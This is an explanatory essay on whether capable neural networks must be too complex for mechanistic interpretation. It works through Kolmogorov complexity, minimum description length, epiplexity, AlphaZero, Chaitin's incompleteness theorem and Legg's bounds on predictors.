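# Does high capability require irreducibly complex models that resist interpretation?

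## The argument that capable models cannot be understood

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by finding the computations its weights carry out. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compared it to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. They hoped success would help developers explain a model's harmful behaviour, and perhaps anticipate the behaviour of models not yet built.

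According to a well-known argument, nobody will be able to understand the most capable networks in mechanistic detail, even though these are the networks it matters most to understand. The argument has three premises: a capable network has to hold a great deal of information, no short description captures that information, and people can understand only what has a short description.

### Networks, features and circuits

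A neural network is a function defined by a long list of numbers, called its weights or parameters. Its input is also a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by a grid of weights, sums the products and applies a simple nonlinear step, such as replacing negative results with zero. The intermediate results are called activations, and they change with every input while the weights stay fixed. A neuron is a unit that produces one activation.

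Training begins with random weights. A program repeatedly feeds the network examples, computes the loss (the average penalty for its predictions) and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. No person chooses the final values. For a language model, the examples are text, and the loss is the average number of bits or nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) needed to encode each token (a word or piece of a word) using the model's predictions. Capability means how well a model performs, measured either by this loss or by scores on stated tasks, and one measure can improve without the other.

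Most current language models are transformers. Elhage and colleagues describe the design as a running sum, the residual stream, which starts as a vector for each token. Each block of the network reads from the stream and adds its output back. Within a block, an attention layer moves information between token positions, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. A last step converts the stream into a score for every possible next token. GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 of these blocks.

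To see what a transformer computes, Elhage and colleagues analyzed very small ones without MLP layers. A transformer with no layers uses only the current token, so at best it can approximate a table of which token tends to follow which ("Obama" after "Barack"). A transformer with one attention layer also learns tables in which an earlier token changes the odds of the next one. Two-layer transformers develop "induction heads", which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. The team had much less success with MLP layers, which hold most of the weights in an ordinary transformer.

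An induction head is part of a circuit, a small set of network parts and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. Circuits operate on features, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines as directions in activation space that correspond to interpretable concepts. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), researchers who find a plausible circuit must also derive predictions from it and test them by intervening on the network.

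Features are hard to find because they share neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A layer with m neurons has at most m directions at right angles to one another. If it represents more than m features, some of their directions overlap, and a readout of one feature picks up interference from others.

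The smallest case has two features and a single number to store them in. Let the features have values f₁ and f₂, never negative, and let the network store h = f₁ − f₂. If only f₁ is active, h is positive and equals f₁. If only f₂ is active, h is negative and equals −f₂. The network can therefore recover f₁ from the positive part of h, and f₂ from the negative part with its sign flipped. This fails only when both features are active at once, which hardly ever happens if they are rare. Shi and colleagues report that the share of variance left unexplained by a nonlinear readout like this one approaches zero as the features get rarer, whereas every linear readout leaves at least half unexplained. Interpreting such a network is hard because nobody has the list of features in advance, so researchers must estimate it, usually from activations. The theory itself is also provisional. *Scaling Monosemanticity*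 (2026), which extracted features from Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, calls it useful in practice but little tested.

### Lillicrap and Kording's argument

Superposition can obscure a simple computation as easily as a complicated one. Even a perfect method for undoing superposition would not resolve the difficulty raised in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019), an essay for neuroscientists.

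The argument starts from the contrast between the code that defines a network and the weights that training produces. Fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and students who study those lines come to understand them. Training then produces millions of weights. Anyone can inspect every weight and activation and still have no idea how the network distinguishes a cat from a dog or why it selects one Go move over another. The contrast has since become starker. Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt*, from February 2026, trains and runs a small GPT in 200 lines of plain Python, and Karpathy regards everything else as efficiency. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026).

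Lillicrap and Kording attribute the difference to compressibility and illustrate it with two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules cannot be beaten. Go has more than 10 to the power of 10⁴⁸ games, or about 10¹⁶⁰⁰ if one allows 800 moves with 100 reasonable options each. Knowledge that halves such a number barely helps. They describe the rules of good Go play as heavy-tailed, meaning that any small set of rules leaves out a lot of information about how to play better. Writers of instructional books have long tried to condense the game, largely without success.

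A large number of possible games does not by itself show that a game lacks a short winning strategy. Nim, in which players remove counters from heaps, can have as many possible games as one likes, yet its winning strategy can be written in one line of arithmetic. The better evidence about Go is that people have searched hard for a short strategy and have not found one. This does not prove that none exists, and Lillicrap and Kording say only that no compact way of valuing a position is known.

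Lillicrap and Kording also argue from people's knowledge of the world. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. These facts, like a very large number of others, can't be derived from a principle and have to be learned from the world. They cite estimates that people know roughly 30,000 categories of object and more than a megabyte of information about their own language. A system that matches people's full range of abilities should therefore be less compressible than one that only plays Go. They add that the compression methods of the time could not readily reduce image classifiers for ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs, below about 100,000 free parameters, and that the reduced networks were no more readable. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, drew a similar conclusion from the history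 of AI research, calling the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex".

Lillicrap and Kording doubted that mid-level descriptions could capture networks and brains as well as temperature and pressure capture a gas. Temperature and pressure let us predict and control a gas without tracking every atom. But the atoms in a gas are interchangeable and have short memories, whereas each brain cell may be unique and may carry traces of its whole history. Lillicrap and Kording granted that a lossy description of, say, eye movements might be useful, but argued that a compact summary of such a system could not do the system's job in a domain that is itself impossible to summarise.

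They concluded that researchers should aim to understand how a network learns, through its architecture, loss function and learning rule. This moves most of the information elsewhere without removing it. Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, pointed out that the dataset is an "undeniably non-compact" part of any such description. The description explains where the weights came from, but someone who wants to know whether a particular model will misbehave needs more than that.

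The essay also describes what would count against its argument. An "intermediate language" might let people write code that directly constructs a network for image recognition or Go, without training, or some superhuman reader might understand what people cannot. Researchers first tested the former possibility, in part, late in 2026. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) recounts a team's report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had written game-playing networks from scratch, weight by weight. A three-day replication, *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), found that writing the weights depended on first having a strategy that could be written as an ordinary program. Two models translated Astra's network for the game Breakout back into Python that played exactly the same games. On handwritten digits, for which there was no program to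 convert, Astra's network did worse than a simple template classifier. The experiment was small, but the networks succeeded and failed about where Lillicrap and Kording would have expected.

### The three premises

Stated in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Broad capability requires much information.
2. That information has no much shorter description.
3. People can understand only what has a short description.

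Therefore highly capable models resist mechanistic understanding.

Lillicrap and Kording are less sure of the later steps than of the first. They call the world "arguably" incompressible and say compactness has been necessary for understanding "at least so far".

Later authors have tried to turn the argument into a theorem. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, where simplicity means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. This follows almost directly from the definition, because a perfect explanation would be a program for the model's behaviour. The theorem doesn't show how long the shortest program is, which is the question in premise 2, and the size of the weights on disk gives only an upper limit.

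In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove a theorem that accounts for performance. It shows that four conditions cannot all hold: the environment is complex, the model performs well in it, the explanation is short enough for people to interpret, and the explanation is completely faithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reproduces what the network computes. Complete faithfulness requires that a reader can use the explanation to calculate the model's output probabilities to any desired precision. The theorem states that the model's expected log-perplexity (a measure of how little probability it gives the correct output) plus the length of the explanation is at least the expected Kolmogorov complexity of a correct output given its input, up to small terms.

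This bound is much weaker than it sounds. A program that prints an output is about as long as the output, so the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than one typical output. For a chatbot, that may be a page of text, which a person can read without difficulty. The theorem therefore does not show that a faithful explanation of a large model must be too long to read. Suzuki and Wang recommend giving up complete faithfulness in practice and explaining the parts of the behaviour that matter for the application, but one can accept this advice for other reasons.

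Philosophers have also written about premise 3. In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) discuss the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's dictum that comprehension is compression, and argue that the two are not the same thing. Kepler reduced two decades of planetary observations to three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened the records by abbreviating them, but would have understood the planets no better as a result. Queloz and Beckmann trace the human preference for short principles partly to limited memory and partly to people's need to show others that they understand something and to pass that understanding on. A system trained only for prediction has neither reason to prefer short principles, and they expect it to tend towards "opaque understanding", which predicts well in a form nobody can read.

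### The opposing view

Capable networks generalise, meaning they do well on inputs that were not in their training data. A network that had only stored its examples could not do this, so a capable network must have learned regularities that old and new inputs share. Regularities allow a shorter description, and *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) equates structure with compressibility on these grounds. The natural world has laws, training data inherit structure from the world, and models generalise to the extent that they learn that structure. On this view, success at a wide range of tasks is evidence that a model contains something compact to find.

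Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives the idea a mathematical form. Suppose a model makes errors at some rate on n independent training examples, and let K be the length in bits of its shortest description given the architecture. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error rate ≤ training error rate + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

A model that fits its data and has low Kolmogorov complexity (K) must do well on new data. Nobody can compute K, but the size of a compressed file of the model's weights gives an upper limit. Wilson cites a bound based on this limit that caps the error of an image classifier with millions of parameters at 16.6%. The formula doesn't include the number of parameters. Wilson gives the example of a high-order polynomial with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. It could trace almost any curve, but it fits a straight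 line if the data lie on one.

Large size may then help training without making what the model learns more complicated. Wilson cites measurements in which larger networks ended training with fewer effective parameters, meaning fewer directions in which the data constrain the weights. He attributes this to simple solutions filling a larger share of the space of possible weights as a network grows, which makes them easier to find. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats this bias toward simple functions as a form of data compression. It also notes that a simple function may rely on a cue that is easy to extract but unreliable.

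Not all philosophers and theorists accept the link between simplicity and generalisation. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) objects that the classical proofs connect generalisation to the simplicity of a whole class of models, while the newer accounts appeal to the simplicity of an individual network without any such proof. Wilson's inequality does apply to individual networks, but only under a coding scheme fixed before anyone sees the data, so it gives a stronger guarantee for a shorter code, which shows little about simplicity in any deeper sense.

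A more serious gap for interpretability is that the inequality compares K with n, and n is now enormous. Suppose a model whose shortest description is a trillion bits, or 125 gigabytes, is trained on ten trillion examples, treated as independent. The square-root term is about 0.19, so the guarantee is still informative, yet no one could read the description in a lifetime. Good generalisation shows that a model is compact relative to its data, which doesn't make it short enough for a person to read. Wilson also notes that many language models are not overparametrised, so the results about surplus parameters may not carry over to them.

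### Three claims that need separating

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three separate claims as one: that capable models are complex now, that they must be complex, and that complexity prevents understanding.

Hardly anyone disputes that today's capable models are complex, at least judging by their stored weights. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) gives the download size of Qwen3.5-397B, an open model from Alibaba, as 807 gigabytes.

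The claim that capable models must be complex covers every possible model with the same capability, so the large size of existing models is poor evidence for it. In August 2026 Willison noted that Qwen 3.8 27B, with 27 billion parameters, scored within one point of models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark. Most of the larger models' parameters were therefore unnecessary for that score. But 27 billion numbers are still far too many for a person to read, and a benchmark score may miss the many small facts about the world on which Lillicrap and Kording rested their case.

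Whether complexity prevents understanding depends on people as well as models. A telephone directory has no short description, but people understand it because anyone who knows how the entries are arranged can look up one and ignore the rest. The transformer with no blocks that Elhage and colleagues analysed is similar, a big table that can be explained in one sentence. If a large network is mostly such tables plus a modest amount of machinery for consulting them, premises 1 and 2 could both be true without making interpretability much harder. Critics who regard networks as complex systems expect the parts to depend on one another so heavily that no entry means much alone. If they are right, looking up entries one at a time will not work.

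## Ways to measure the complexity of a model

A model's complexity can mean its number of parameters, its file size or the length of the shortest program that reproduces it. These figures can differ by a factor of thousands for the same network. None of them separates structure, which someone studying the model might want to understand, from noise, so theorists have also proposed measures that try to do so.

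### Parameters and stored size

The parameter count does not depend on how precise the weights are or whether they affect the model's output. A neuron adds the same number of parameters even if the next layer multiplies its output by zero.

Stored size is the parameter count times the number of bits per weight. The Qwen3.5-397B file, for instance, uses about 16 bits per weight. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. At 4 bits per weight, it would shrink the file to about a quarter of its size without changing the parameter count.

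Even a network's stored size can greatly exceed the information it contains. Before training, a program sets the network's weights with a random-number generator, which starts from a short number called a seed. A billion such weights at 16 bits each occupy 2 gigabytes, yet anyone with the generator and the seed can recreate them with a few lines of code. Training adds information, but Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the size of the weights can still significantly overstate how much the network contains, particularly for a large model trained on relatively little data.

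### The shortest program

Kolmogorov complexity removes this kind of waste. Fix an interpreter U, meaning a program that runs other programs. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits x is then

K(x) = the smallest |p| such that U(p) = x,

where |p| is the length of the program p in bits. The program may run for as long as it likes. An example in Chaitin's *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems* (1974) is a string of a million copies of 000101. It has 6 million bits, but a one-line instruction specifies it.

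The choice of interpreter matters little for long strings. Shen (2015) explains in *Around Kolmogorov complexity* that a program written for another interpreter will run on U with a translator in front of it, so switching to U adds at most the length of the translator. Shen also shows by counting that most strings have no short description. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻⁷ programs shorter than n − 7 bits, so fewer than 1% of them have a description that saves more than 7 bits.

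No program can compute K(x) for every x. Running all short programs in parallel and recording the shortest one that has printed x so far gives an upper bound on K(x) that improves with time. But a shorter program may still be running, and no general method can determine whether it will ever stop.

For a neural network, one also has to decide whether x is the weights or the function they compute. Shuffling the neurons of a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the weight file but not the function. Recording an arbitrary order of 1,000 neurons takes about 8,500 bits, and that order doesn't affect the network's behaviour. The shortest program that behaves like the network can therefore be shorter than the shortest one that prints its weights.

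### Exact and approximate descriptions

Kolmogorov complexity requires every bit to be right, whereas compression experiments accept a small loss of performance. What they estimate, for a network f and a tolerance ε, is

K_ε(f) = the smallest |p| such that loss(p) ≤ loss(f) + ε,

where p is any program that makes the same kind of predictions as f. Each successful experiment puts an upper limit on this quantity.

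The approximate measure is directly relevant to whether a capability requires a complex model, because p need not resemble f. But for the same reason, a short p may reveal little about f, because two models with equal losses can make different mistakes and reach their correct answers in different ways.

The tolerance can also hide many missing facts. Suppose a fact comes up once in a million tokens, and a model that lacks it needs 10 extra bits at that point. Removing the fact raises the average loss by 0.00001 bits per token. A compressed model could lack a thousand such facts and its loss would rise by only 0.01 bits per token. Lillicrap and Kording's facts about balloons are of this kind, so a small rise in loss does not show that a compressed model has kept them.

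### Separating structure from noise

The minimum description length principle (MDL) puts a price on such facts instead of setting a tolerance. Given data x and a set of candidate models, it selects the model H that achieves the minimum in

L(x) = min over H of [L(H) − log₂ P(x | H)].

Here L(H) is the number of bits needed to specify the model, and the second term is the number of bits needed to encode the data with the model's probabilities. Suppose 900 of 1,000 coin tosses are heads. With a fair-coin model, the data need 1,000 bits. With a model that gives heads a 90% chance, they need about 469 bits, plus perhaps 10 bits to state the bias. A model that lists every toss leaves nothing to encode but itself takes 1,000 bits, so the biased-coin model has the lowest total, at about 479 bits.

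Under MDL, a fact that takes 100 bits to store and saves 10 bits each time it appears is worth storing if it appears more than ten times. The best model therefore tends to grow with the amount of data. MDL's main weakness is that it doesn't specify how to encode models. Finzi and colleagues note that a model may have a short description under one code and a very long one under another. Some researchers encode a neural network's training process instead of listing its weights, as in *Requential Coding* (2026).

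Sophistication avoids the choice of code by using Kolmogorov complexity for the model too. Kolmogorov presented the underlying idea in Tallinn in 1973. The model is now a set S of strings that includes x. Given S, one can always identify x by its position in a list of the members, which takes log₂|S| bits. If no other way of identifying x saves more than a few bits, c, then x is a typical member of S, and S captures all the regularities in x. Sophistication is the complexity of the simplest such set:

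soph(x) = the smallest K(S) such that K(x | S) > log₂|S| − c,

where K(x | S) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given S. Suppose x has zeros in the even positions and coin tosses in the odd ones. S can be the set of all strings of that length with zeros in the even positions, which takes one line to describe.

Sophistication has no time limit, so it is close to zero for almost any string one might encounter. *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* (2024) proves that a very simple set can serve as the model for any string that holds little information about which programs eventually halt. The paper concludes that two-part descriptions need some restriction, and that the theory does not apply to strings in the physical world, which include files of trained weights.

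### Adding a time limit

Finzi and colleagues restrict the models to programs that finish within a time limit T. Let X be a whole dataset, treated as random. A program P qualifies if, within T steps, it can generate a sample dataset and can also calculate the probability of any dataset it receives. P* is the qualifying program that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where E is the average over possible datasets. The length of this program, |P*|, is the epiplexity of X. The other term, E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], is the time-bounded entropy, the part that remains unpredictable to an observer with that much time.

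An experiment with cellular automata shows that high entropy doesn't imply high epiplexity. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, and at every step a fixed rule sets each cell from its own value and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under rule 15, the models soon predicted the outcome almost perfectly, and both epiplexity and entropy were low. Under rule 30, the models made no progress, so entropy was maximal and there was no epiplexity. Under rule 54, which was partly predictable, the loss kept falling as the models learned more, and epiplexity was high. Kolmogorov complexity hardly distinguishes the three rules, because there are only 256 such rules and each can be specified in 8 bits.

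Epiplexity is defined for a dataset and a time limit, and a particular network may contain far more information than the best program would. Estimates also come from the best neural networks that researchers manage to train, so a different kind of program might give a lower figure. Theory does little to rule this out. Finzi and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that the epiplexity of some datasets grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their size, but this is much slower than the growth they estimate for some natural data.

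Epiplexity also does not separate the facts a model stores from the mechanisms it uses to compute. If a dataset consists of millions of questions and answers about one telephone directory, the best program stores the directory, so every random digit in it counts towards epiplexity.

### Random and pseudorandom strings

The measures differ most on three cases. The last of them is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go.

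| Measure | n random bits | n pseudorandom bits from a k-bit seed | AlphaZero's network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored size | n | n | Tens of megabytes or more |
| Kolmogorov complexity | About n | At most about k | At most the rules plus the training program |
| Sophistication | Near zero | Near zero | At most the rules plus the training program |
| Epiplexity | Near zero | Near zero | Probably large if the time limit rules out retraining |

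A string of n coin tosses almost certainly has a Kolmogorov complexity close to n, which is about the maximum, but there is nothing to understand about it except that it came from coin tosses. Its epiplexity is tiny. A program of c bits that models a fair coin gives a total description of n + c bits, and the entropy term can't be less than n, so the best program has at most c bits. A network that had memorised random labels would also have a high Kolmogorov complexity without being hard to explain.

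Chaitin points out that shortest descriptions are highly random, because any regularity left in one could be used to shorten it. The shortest program for a network would therefore look like noise, and a longer, more orderly program would be easier to read.

A pseudorandom generator stretches a seed of k random bits into a longer string of n bits. No polynomial-time program (roughly, one that runs in a practical time) can reliably tell that string from coin tosses. Modern cryptography rests on the assumption that such generators exist. With a 256-bit seed, a million bits of output have a Kolmogorov complexity of at most 256 bits plus the length of a short program for the generator. This bound still holds when the running time is limited, because the generator is fast.

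Finzi and colleagues prove that, for polynomial-time observers, the output has almost the maximum time-bounded entropy, n bits, and almost no epiplexity, as an outside observer would expect. This differs from Kolmogorov complexity because P has to assign probabilities to the outputs of every possible seed. To recognise that a string came from the generator, P would have to find its seed, and there are 2²⁵⁶ to try.

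So a model can have a short description that people can't find unless they are told it. For example, someone who receives an untrained network's weights without the seed can't find the short description of those weights. If understanding requires a short description, it must be one that people can find.

### AlphaZero's short recipe

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave AlphaZero no knowledge of a game beyond its rules. A neural network with weights θ takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, p, and a forecast of the result, v. The program plays against itself and uses the network to guide a search through possible continuations. The search produces better move probabilities, π. Once a game ends with result z, training adjusts the weights to reduce

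(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises wrong forecasts, the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the third discourages large weights.

AlphaZero trained on 5,000 chips that generated games and 64 that updated the network. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program, after four hours, or about 20,000 chip-hours of self-play. The fully trained version lost none of 100 games against Stockfish. Silver and colleagues used nearly the same settings for all three games, so one training program produced three different networks from three sets of rules.

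According to Finzi and colleagues, the rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, while a network that plays the game has tens of millions of parameters. Even 10 million weights at 32 bits each would fill 40 megabytes. If the rules, the training program and a random seed take 100 kilobytes in all, the Kolmogorov complexity of the weights is at most about 1/400 of their stored size. Reproducing the exact weights would require thousands of chips to run their operations in a fixed order, but another run of the training program should produce a network of similar strength.

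The same reasoning applies to any model that learns only from data a short program can generate. The model's weights are also the output of a short program, so its Kolmogorov complexity and sophistication are low, no matter how large or capable it becomes. But a program that recreates the weights of a model trained on human writing may need to contain much of that writing.

With unlimited time, a program can play chess perfectly without learning. The minimax method follows every line of play to the end, assumes that both sides choose their best moves, and works back to the value of the current position. The program is short, but its running time grows exponentially with the size of the board. Minimax is also a short program for valuing a Go position, so Lillicrap and Kording's Go example works only for strategies that a player has time to carry out.

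A player with one minute per move cannot run minimax or repeat 20,000 chip-hours of self-play, so it needs the results of that computation stored in its weights. A time limit can therefore make AlphaZero complex when it would otherwise be simple. Finzi and colleagues describe the information in the network as created by computation.

Whether AlphaZero counts as complex depends on the time limit T. If T were long enough to cover the whole training run, a program could retrain the network before playing, and the short recipe would qualify again. AlphaZero counts as complex only if T is long enough to run the network but too short to train it. Even then, nobody has proved that fast, strong chess requires a long program.

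Finzi and colleagues observed such a reversal on a small scale with rule 54. They trained some models to predict the row of cells after 64 steps directly, and others to write out intermediate rows first. With little computing power, the direct models did better, and they learned more structure as the budget grew. Past a certain budget, the step-by-step models did better and the estimated epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because these models had learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly. Finzi and colleagues regard this as uncommon. For natural data and realistic budgets, they expect more computation to reveal more structure.

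For interpretability, the relevant time limit is how long a person can spend working through a description of the model. Nobody can work through AlphaZero's training recipe by hand to see why the network prefers one move to another. Researchers have found some familiar chess concepts inside the network, but they have no complete account of how it plays.

### Chaitin's theorem

The AlphaZero weights have a known short description. Other networks might have one that nobody has found, and a theorem of Chaitin's shows that we cannot prove otherwise for any particular network. For any set of axioms and rules of proof that yields only true statements about complexity, there is a number L such that no specific string can be proved to have Kolmogorov complexity greater than L.

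The proof is by contradiction. If, for some very large L, there were a proof that a particular string has complexity above L, a program could go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one that establishes K(s) > L for some string s, and print s. This program needs a fixed number of bits to check proofs and about log₂ L bits to write down L, so it is shorter than L bits once L is large enough. A program shorter than L bits would then print s, which contradicts K(s) > L, so no such proof exists.

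Standard mathematics cannot prove that the complexity of any particular string exceeds a certain low threshold. Shen estimates that this threshold is at most about 100,000 bits (12.5 kilobytes) for the usual theories and programming languages, and Finzi and colleagues put it at a few thousand bits. Shen gives the example of a string produced by a million coin tosses. Its complexity almost certainly exceeds 100,000 bits, but standard mathematics cannot prove that it does.

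Chaitin took the threshold to reflect the amount of information in the axioms. *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* (Raatikainen, 1998) disputes this, showing that the value depends on how programs are encoded and that, for any given theory, a contrived encoding can make it zero. The exact number therefore has no deep meaning, but under any ordinary encoding it is tiny compared with the size of a modern network.

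Someone who finds a short description of a network can prove it exists by running it, but the theorem rules out proving that a particular network has no short description if the proposed minimum length is above the threshold. The same limit applies to proofs of high sophistication, since a string with high sophistication must also have high Kolmogorov complexity.

Approximate descriptions have the same problem. Suppose there were a proof that every program matching a certain network's loss, within some tolerance, is longer than L. If L is large enough, a program shorter than L could search for the proof, print the network and run it. This program would match the network's loss, which contradicts the proof.

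Weaker claims can still be proved. Shen's counting argument shows that most long strings are complex without identifying a particular one, and similar arguments can show that models need many bits on average across a range of possible worlds. In principle, one could also prove that no program shorter than L bits reproduces the network within T steps, by running every such program for T steps. This is consistent with Chaitin's theorem, but nobody could do it in practice for L = 100,000, because there are about 2^100,000 programs to run.

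Calling a particular large network irreducible can therefore mean either that every attempt to shorten its description has failed so far, or that such attempts must fail under stated limits. These limits might apply to running time, the form of the description or the rise in loss.

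## Whether a powerful predictor must be complex

Chaitin's theorem allows a proof that every program able to do some task must be long, provided the proof names none of them. Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) gives such a proof for predicting sequences of bits. Language models have a similar task, predicting the next token, so this proof is the nearest thing premise 1 has to a mathematical foundation.

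Legg started from Solomonoff induction, a method from 1964 that predicts by averaging over all programs that fit the data so far, with more weight on the shorter ones. It learns any sequence a program can generate and takes only a few lines to define, but no computer can run it. Legg asked whether a method that computers can run could be as general and as short.

### Sequences that defeat a predictor

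A sequence ω = x₁x₂x₃… is an endless string of bits. It is computable if some program prints it, and K(ω) is its Kolmogorov complexity. A predictor p is a program that takes the bits so far, always halts, and outputs a guess at the next bit. It learns to predict ω if there is a number m such that

p(x₁…xₖ) = xₖ₊₁ for every k ≥ m.

The predictor can therefore make any finite number of mistakes, provided that they eventually stop. It also has unlimited time, memory and data.

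Even on these generous terms, every predictor p fails on some computable sequence. To construct one, run p on the empty string and let x₁ be the opposite of its guess. Then run p on x₁, let x₂ be the opposite of that guess, and so on. For example, if p guesses 0 first and then always repeats the last bit, the construction gives 101010…, and p is wrong every time. Probabilistic predictors also fail, because the construction can always choose the bit to which p assigns the lower probability.

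The philosopher Hilary Putnam had used a similar argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find formal rules for induction. As Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains, Putnam showed that no computable method can eventually detect every computable pattern. Legg added an account of how complex the troublesome sequence is. A program that prints it needs only a copy of p and a short instruction to flip each guess, so

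K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c,

where c is the length of that instruction and does not depend on p.

### The bound

Let Cₙ be the set of computable sequences with complexity of at most n bits, and suppose that p learns to predict all of them. The sequence that defeats p cannot be in Cₙ, so its complexity is greater than n. But its complexity is also at most K(p) + c. Therefore

K(p) > n − c.

A predictor that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex.

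Legg also described a predictor that comes close to this minimum. It stores one number, h, which is how many programs of up to n bits print endless sequences. To predict bit k + 1, it runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 bits. It ignores those that disagree with the data and copies the next bit from the first one left. A program that prints only finitely many bits may be among the h early on, but it drops out once k is large enough. The endless programs that are wrong eventually disagree with the data. Since h is less than 2ⁿ⁺¹, the whole predictor takes at most

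n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1) + c′

bits, where c′ is the length of the fixed code. For n = 1,000, the logarithmic term is about 20 bits.

This predictor is complex but not hard to understand. The previous paragraph explains how it works, and nearly all of the program's length is the number h, which no general method can compute. The theorem gives premise 1 a lower bound on program length, but a long program can still have a mechanism that is easy to explain.

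### What mathematics cannot prove about such predictors

Legg also showed that, for any consistent set of axioms able to express such claims, once n passes some threshold, those axioms can't be used to prove that any specific program learns all of Cₙ. Otherwise, as in Chaitin's argument, a short program could search for such a proof and print the predictor in it, making that predictor far less complex than the bound allows. Legg estimated that the threshold would be around n = 1,000 for reasonable choices of axioms and programming language.

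He concluded that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. That may be true, but the theorem concerns only one kind of guarantee, that a specific program will eventually predict every sequence in Cₙ. Engineers can do without this guarantee. They can still prove that a program learns a narrower class of sequences, or explain how it arrives at a particular prediction. For example, mathematicians can prove that the predictor built around h works if h is correct, even though for large n they cannot prove that any particular value of h is correct.

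### Time limits

Legg remarked that the bound also holds for measures of complexity that take running time into account, because flipping a bit takes almost no time. If p needs at most T steps for each prediction, the sequence that p fails to predict can be generated in barely more than T steps per bit. A predictor that has to run about as fast as the programs whose output it predicts therefore still needs about n bits to cover all programs of up to n bits.

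A slower predictor can be simple. Legg described a single short program that learns every sequence whose first k bits take fewer than 2ᵏ steps to compute, for all large k. This includes every sequence that anyone could compute in practice. After seeing k bits, the predictor runs every program of up to k bits for 2ᵏ⁺¹ steps and predicts the next bit using the first program whose output matches the bits so far. But after only 100 bits, it would need about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps to make its next guess.

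Legg also proved that, for any n, there are sequences that no predictor shorter than about n bits can learn. We know from the short program just described that all such sequences are practically impossible to compute. For sequences that a real process could generate, a long predictor is needed only because the predictor's time is limited, as with AlphaZero.

### How far the theorem supports premise 1

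The bound applies to predictors that learn every sequence in Cₙ, including sequences constructed to make a particular predictor fail. No one constructs English text or photographs this way, so a short predictor could fail on the sequence constructed against it and still do well on all the data people care about.

A simple predictor can also learn sequences far more complex than itself. A predictor that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that eventually becomes all zeros, however complicated its beginning. A program that looks for repetition can learn a sequence that repeats the same block of a million random bits forever. That sequence has a complexity of about a million bits, but the program doesn't need to contain the block in advance because it reads the bits from the data.

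That example is close to Lillicrap and Kording's point about balloons, clowns and red rubber. A learner can acquire such facts from its training data, so its initial program doesn't need to contain them. Legg's bound applies to the program before it sees any data. In a language model, this corresponds to the code for the architecture and training, not the weights. That code takes 200 lines in Karpathy's small GPT. A trained model with fixed weights can also be treated as a predictor, since it responds to the text in its prompt. The theorem then shows that the model fails to predict some sequence about as complex as itself, but this doesn't tell us how large a model must be to predict ordinary text.

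The bound also depends on n. The theorem would force a predictor to be as large as the 807-gigabyte Qwen model only if the predictor had to learn every sequence that a program of up to 807 gigabytes can print. If it only had to learn the sequences that programs of up to one kilobyte can print, a predictor of about one kilobyte plus some fixed code would be enough, given sufficient time. The theorem does not establish how large a class of sequences a capable model has to learn.

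### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems are a broader version of the same worry. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that if all possible problems are equally likely, every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples of yes-or-no classification problems.

The proof works by counting. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) considers a function f that takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a number in the same range. Suppose we know that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and want to predict f(0). About 288 quintillion functions fit these three values, and exactly the same number of them give each possible answer for f(0), so the data alone don't favour any answer. Most people would guess f(x) = x, which gives f(0) = 0. But the function x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with arithmetic that wraps around at 19, also fits the data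 and gives f(0) = 9.

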